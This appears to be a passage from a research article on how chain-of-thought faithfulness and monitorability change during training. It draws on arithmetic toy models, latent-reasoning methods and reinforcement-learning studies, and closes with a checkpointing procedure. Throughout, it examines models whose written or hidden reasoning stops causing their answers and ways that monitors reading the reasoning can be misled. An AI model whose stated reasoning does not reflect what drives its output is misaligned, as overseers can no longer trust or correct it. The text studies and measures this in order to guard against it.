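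If p rises steadily, this calculation can't explain why the dispersion of correct words returned towards 1 for a while before it settled at a low value. However, p could have fallen temporarily. A model that begins to write longer strings will at first produce many that aren't words, and the number of different incorrect words peaked at about the same time, which suggests that this happened.

The timing is less precise than the stated range implies. The paper describes the output at step 300 as still approaching the transition and places step 350 within it, although both come after epoch 250. Correct vocabulary grew fastest between steps 250 and 400.

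Hong and Hong know that all-or-nothing scores can make gradual progress look sudden, and they present their own measures as continuous, but a word counts as correct only if every character is correct. A model that gets each character right with a probability of 0.5 gets a three-letter word right about 13% of the time. At 0.9, this rises to about 73%. The text also appears to be generated by choosing the most probable character at each point. If so, a small change in probabilities can replace one character with another throughout the output, even though the model has hardly changed. Tracking the probability the model gives to the remaining letters of real words, such as "ou" after "y", would avoid both problems and show whether the model's predictions change suddenly.

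## Interpreting a model partway through training

A single checkpoint gives one point on each training curve and doesn't show whether it is rising or falling. Suppose a researcher has one checkpoint of the arithmetic model and knows its format score, its accuracy on the final number, its average prediction entropy and its non-flip rate (how often the top answer stays the same when d is replaced at random). At 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise, the readings would be roughly as follows, with entropy values from the idealized models used earlier.

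| Phase | Format score | Accuracy | Prediction entropy | Non-flip rate | Tempting but wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, format following | Rises to 1 | About 1% | Close to 4.57 nats | Possibly high | The model calculates from the prompt and ignores the step |
| 1, stepwise | 1 | About 90% | Up to about 0.8 nats | Near 0 | The model gets the last calculation wrong one time in ten |
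| 2, mixed | 1 | About 90% | Often higher than in Phase 1 | Near 0 | The model has stopped learning or is getting worse |
| 3, skip-step | 1 | About 99% | About 0.1 nats or less | Near 1 | The model has become better at reasoning step by step |

The non-flip rate means little in Phase 0. When a model spreads its probability evenly over the numbers, tiny differences decide which one ranks first. If the same number is always slightly more probable than the rest, replacing d never changes the top answer, and the rate is 1 even though the model can't calculate anything. In some of the runs by Wang and colleagues, the rate first dropped to zero, so it must have started higher.

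Phases 1 and 2 can be impossible to tell apart from the four readings, even though their rules differ. A stepwise model that gives the step's answer a probability of 94% has an average entropy of 0.50 nats, and an ideal mixed model has 0.49. Both have a perfect format score, about 90% accuracy and a non-flip rate near 0.

Measuring entropy separately on agreeing and conflicting chains solves this problem. The stepwise model has an entropy of 0.50 on both, while the mixed model has almost zero entropy on agreeing chains and 4.57 on conflicting ones. The non-flip test already creates conflicts by replacing d, so researchers only need to also record the entropy after the replacement. High entropy indicates a detected conflict only if the model is confident on agreeing chains, because that confidence rules out Phase 0.

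The best checkpoint depends on how it will be used. The Phase 3 model makes about a tenth as many mistakes as the Phase 1 model. But in Phase 1, most wrong answers follow a wrong product, such as 55 for 2 × 9, so a reader can catch them by checking the multiplication. In Phase 3, that check reveals almost nothing about whether the answer is right.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Accuracy can also hide a change in models that don't write out their reasoning. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) studied latent reasoning, in which a network feeds a hidden state back in as its next input instead of turning it into a token. They used two methods to train GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and a version of Llama with about a billion weights.

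The first method, COCONUT, starts with written reasoning. In the GPT-2 run, training then replaced one more written step with a hidden state every five epochs (passes through the training data), up to six steps. The second method, CODI, uses six hidden states from the start. The same model also learns to write out the reasoning, and training makes its hidden states at the answer position more similar between the two ways of reasoning.

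The main task, ProsQA, asks which of two categories something belongs to. A shortened example might read:

Every rove is a timp. Every timp is a zorp. Every lemp is a brill. Is a rove a zorp or a brill?

The answer is "zorp". If we change the second sentence to "Every timp is a brill", the answer becomes "brill". Jin and colleagues made one such change to each test question and used a search program to check that the old answer was now wrong and the new one right. One change was enough for 405 of the 500 questions, but not for the other 95, because they had more than one route to the answer.

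Counterfactual responsiveness is the share of originally correct answers that change correctly after the edit:

responsiveness = P(correct after the edit | correct before the edit)
= (share of pairs with both answers correct) / (accuracy on the original questions)

For COCONUT on GPT-2, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% between epochs 11 and 20, while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The counts at selected checkpoints show when this happened:

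| Epoch | Steps replaced by hidden states | Accuracy | Pairs with both answers correct | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 53.8% | 172 | 79% |
| 10 | 1 | 67.9% | 198 | 72% |
| 15 | 2 | 79.5% | 220 | 68% |
| 16 | 3 | 83.7% | 128 | 38% |
| 20 | 3 | 90.6% | 104 | 28% |
| 48 | 6 | 96.5% | 65 | 17% |

Two runs with other seeds showed a similar drop between epochs 15 and 16. In the Llama model, responsiveness fell by 42 percentage points over the corresponding part of training, again while accuracy rose.

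On GPT-2, CODI's responsiveness was zero after the first epoch, stayed below 1% through epoch 18 and reached only 3.8% at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The late checkpoints of CODI and COCONUT look similarly unresponsive, but only COCONUT had learned to follow the edits and then lost the ability.

Responsiveness was this low because the COCONUT model systematically kept its old answer. Choosing between the two categories at random would have given a responsiveness of about 50%. A comparison model that answered without reasoning had a responsiveness of 0.3% but an accuracy of 80%, so ProsQA probably contains some cue that usually predicts the right answer and that the edit doesn't change.

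Any edit to a question might also have lowered the models' accuracy. To test this, Jin and colleagues made edits that left the answer unchanged. At epoch 48, the model was 97% accurate after these edits but only 21% accurate on the same questions after edits that changed the answer. This rules out a general failure on edited questions. However, a model that ignored every edit would also do well when the answer stayed the same, so answer-changing edits may still be especially unfamiliar to the model.

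Responsiveness measures something different from the non-flip rate because its edit changes the question instead of a reasoning step. A skip-step arithmetic model would be highly responsive even though it ignores the written step.

### The influence of the hidden states

To see whether the hidden states mattered, the researchers replaced them all with random noise of the same size. On ProsQA, this changed 13.9% of COCONUT's answers at epoch 6 and none at epoch 48. Responsiveness also fell over training, but the declining effect of the hidden states may not explain why. At epoch 15, when responsiveness was still 68%, the replacement changed only 6.5% of answers. Every question still had at least one written step then, so the model may have followed the edits largely through the text.

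The hidden states also lost influence on questions where the model kept following the edit. For 41 such pairs, noise lowered the model's preference for its answer on the edited question by a median of 1.93 nats at epoch 15 and 0.13 nats at epoch 48. A model can thus respond correctly to a change in the question even when its hidden states hardly affect the answer.

The decline didn't occur on every task. Jin and colleagues trained separate COCONUT models on two versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One version offered two possible answers, and the other required the model to generate the numerical answer.

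| | Two options | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by noise, epoch 4 | 31.6% | 64.1% |
| Answers changed by noise, epoch 25 | 10.1% | 87.4% |
| Validation accuracy with hidden reasoning | 86.8% | 35.6% |
| Validation accuracy with written reasoning | 82.8% | 44.6% |

The heights of the two trends aren't comparable, because a random choice between two options leaves the answer unchanged half the time. The trends' opposite directions are more informative, and they remained when the researchers inserted hidden states from other questions instead of noise. It may be easier to find the answer without a full calculation when there are only two options. But each version had only one training run and its own starting model, so the answer format may not be the cause.

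The result also depends on what replaces the hidden states. In the final Llama model trained with CODI, replacing them with noise changed 1.4% of the ProsQA answers, while replacing them with zeros changed 36.9%. Zeros may push the network into a state it never encounters in training, so a large effect doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden states contain useful reasoning.

### Testing the cause of the drop

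The largest drop in responsiveness came when COCONUT replaced the third written step, but it might have happened at that point in training anyway. Jin and colleagues therefore restarted training from epoch 15 and waited six more epochs before replacing the third step. Responsiveness stayed between 64% and 69% during the delay, then fell from 65% to 44% in the first epoch after the replacement. It fell most, from 63% to 25%, on questions with three reasoning steps, which now had no written steps left.

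This is strong evidence that replacing the step caused the drop. It also suggested a remedy. When COCONUT removes a written step, it also removes the text that the model would have learned to predict there. The researchers restored part of this by training each hidden state to predict the first token of the step's result:

loss = −[Σ ln p(written token) + Σ ln p(first token of the result | hidden state)] / number of terms

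This step-level supervision raised final responsiveness from 10% to 30% and accuracy from 90% to 96% in runs that branched off at epoch 5, before any replacement. It didn't prevent the initial drop, and the model was still far less responsive than one with written reasoning, which reached 73% responsiveness but only 76% accuracy.

Another remedy was to mix in examples from earlier stages, with more of their steps written out. This made no difference when all the reasoning was hidden. When the model could write out the later steps, it raised responsiveness from 10% to 53% but lowered accuracy from 90% to 84%. These remedies are a proof of concept on one model and one task.

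### Prolonged training and clean data

Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged training on written reasoning may reduce faithfulness, particularly in supervised fine-tuning, where a pretrained model learns to reproduce example answers. Their results support this only when the reasoning steps are noisy. The COCONUT experiment also doesn't support it as a general rule, since six more epochs on the same kind of data did no damage.

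Their other advice, to use clean data, also needs qualifying, because the steps have to be clean relative to the prompts. With step noise held at 10%, lowering prompt noise from 10% to 1% made the arithmetic model less faithful, moving it from mixed reasoning to skipping the step.

Examples with a wrong step and a right answer do the most harm, because they reward a model for ignoring the step. If this holds for larger models, someone would have to check the steps in reasoning examples as well as the final answers, since filtering by answers alone keeps these examples.

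Results from larger models don't suggest that supervised fine-tuning is the main risk. *RFEval* (2026) tests whether models' answers stay consistent with their reasoning after an intervention on that reasoning. In two model families, supervised fine-tuning preserved or slightly improved this kind of faithfulness, while subsequent reinforcement learning consistently reduced it. The paper compares models before and after each kind of training, so its results don't show whether faithfulness would fall in a much longer supervised run.

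### Reinforcement learning and dependence on the reasoning

Reinforcement learning differs from the arithmetic experiment because it usually rewards only the final answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied its effect on Qwen2.5-3B in 40 reasoning tasks. They cut the model's reasoning off at different points, made the model answer immediately, and calculated

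causal importance = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where pₖ is the probability of the original answer after k tokens of reasoning and p_T its probability after all T tokens. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. A value near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it began to write.

Causal importance fell in 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 in 18. In tasks where the final reasoning was neither causally important nor clear enough for another model to find the answer, models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. The written reasoning may have little influence simply because the model doesn't need it, much like the step in Phase 3.

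Causal importance can be low even when the model relies on its reasoning. If a model finds the answer after a fifth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it, cutting the reasoning short at most points will leave the answer unchanged, even though the first fifth was essential. A change in causal importance during training could therefore partly reflect a change in when the answer appears in the text.

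Supervised fine-tuning helped in this experiment. On eight tasks with low causal importance, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, leaving out the final answers. With 64 or 512 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 by the end of the later reinforcement learning. Without the supervised training, it fell from about 0.1 to 0.05. This is evidence that good reasoning examples help, but the supervised training was far too short to test the warning about prolonged training.

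### Reinforcement learning and monitorability

Other studies measure monitorability, which is how well someone can detect the causes of a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed it in two models with about 1.5 and 4 billion weights through 800 steps of reinforcement learning. Their main tests added hints to the questions, and a separate model read the reasoning to judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is

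monitorability = (share of influenced answers detected) × (share of other answers correctly cleared)

A monitor that detects 80% of influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Averaged over both models, the gains depended on the training data:

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
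| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, though the size of the gap between early and later gains is uncertain. The early gain is measured at the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, and picking the best of several noisy measurements makes the early gain look larger and the later gain smaller. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes an early improvement in faithfulness followed by a plateau.

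Checkpoints with lower entropy tended to be more monitorable. In the arithmetic model, low entropy can accompany either stepwise or skip-step reasoning, so this correlation can't be a general guide. In more monitorable checkpoints, the answer also tended to attend more to the prompt and less to the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability, since the reasoning may look informative without causing the answer.

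They therefore also changed the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. In the larger model, the results mostly agreed with the monitorability scores, which makes this worry less serious. In the smaller model, the agreement varied by task.

OpenAI's much larger study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, is the clearest evidence against a general decline. It found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even at the scale of the most capable models at the time. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, adds that monitorability improves when models reason for longer. But Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer reasoning *during training* made a small model less monitorable, so the effect may depend on when the longer reasoning is allowed.

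Comparisons of finished models also give some evidence that reinforcement learning improves faithfulness. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models mention a cue that changed their answer. DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on reasoning was the strongest predictor of faithfulness in its sample, though there were exceptions among the Grok and Gemini models. Finished models differ in many other ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of one kind of training.

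Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measure different things. A model can learn to mention hints more often while its answers depend less on the rest of its reasoning. Yu and colleagues would then report a decline and Chua and Evans an improvement, and both could be right. The warning from the arithmetic experiment is about dependence on the written step, so studies that change or cut off the reasoning are the most relevant. They show that this dependence often, but not always, falls during reinforcement learning.

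A decline can also be reversed. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened the link between reasoning and output in three models. Further training that rewarded a stronger statistical link restored most or all of the lost monitorability. *FaithRL* (2026) rewarded individual reasoning steps and raised the share of faithful steps by 31.1% on tasks like those in training, but by only 6.5% on other tasks.

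Rewarding faithfulness can also fail. In *Why2Speak* (2026), it brought no measurable improvement over rewarding accuracy alone, probably because the models' outputs depended mostly on whether any reasoning was present, not on its content. A model could then earn the reward without relying more on that content.

### A practical procedure

To find out when and why the arithmetic model changes its rule, researchers should save the untrained network, training steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, every 100th step up to 10,000, every 1,000th step after that, and the final network. The checkpoints are densest early on because the five-layer model went through its intermediate phases within the first 10,000 steps. The 164 checkpoints take up about 0.4 gigabytes per run at four bytes per weight. The optimizer's state should be saved as well, so that training can resume from any checkpoint under different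 conditions. If the training schedule changes, the model should also be saved immediately before and after each change.

The main test should use the same new chains at every checkpoint, with at least 1,000 agreeing and 1,000 conflicting ones. The model's own mistakes supply too few conflicts. If one step in ten is wrong, 1,000 chains contain only about 100 conflicts, and a rate near 50% then has a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 conflicts. A separate test should use the model's own steps, with the results split by whether d was correct. Another 1,000 chains from the training data will show whether the model has begun to memorize.

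Record the loss for each token, along with the entropy at the answer and the probabilities of the prompt's answer and the step's answer. Then change the prompt and the step independently. Starting from 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 →, four changes give a clear set of predictions:

| Changed text | Stepwise | Mixed | Skip-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 9 − 19 → 55 − 19 → | 36 | Even spread | 96 |
| 3 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → | 96 | Even spread | 8 |
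| 3 × 9 − 19 → 27 − 19 → | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 × 6 − 19 → 18 − 19 → | 96 | 96 | 96 |

The first two changes separate the three rules. The last two are controls, because the prompt and the step still agree and every rule gives the same answer. A model that fails the controls can't yet calculate reliably, so its non-flip rate is hard to interpret. Any replacement that doesn't change the implied answer should be left out.

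Tests of larger models should separate the questions that the model can answer without written reasoning from those it can't. Each checkpoint needs its own split, because the model may learn to answer more questions without written reasoning as training continues. Experiments that change the written reasoning also need a control with the same format and length but irrelevant content. Otherwise, as in *Why2Speak*, the test may only measure whether any reasoning is present.

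When the rule changes between two checkpoints, researchers can look for the mechanism by patching internal activations in both. They can then resume training from the earlier checkpoint twice, once with the original data and once with correct steps. If the model learns to skip the step only with the original data, the noise in that data is causing the change. The delayed replacement in the COCONUT experiment used the same principle.

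The whole experiment is worth running with ten random seeds, which takes a little over eight hours of computing for the three-layer model. If all ten runs end in the same phase, we can be 95% confident that other outcomes occur in less than about 26% of runs. With three seeds, the limit is 63%. Ten runs may take too much computing for a large model, but even three can show whether a difference between training methods exceeds the variation between seeds. In *Why2Speak*, results varied more among three runs with the same reward than between rewards. It is better to plot each run separately, because averaging runs that change abruptly at different times produces a smooth curve that matches none of them.
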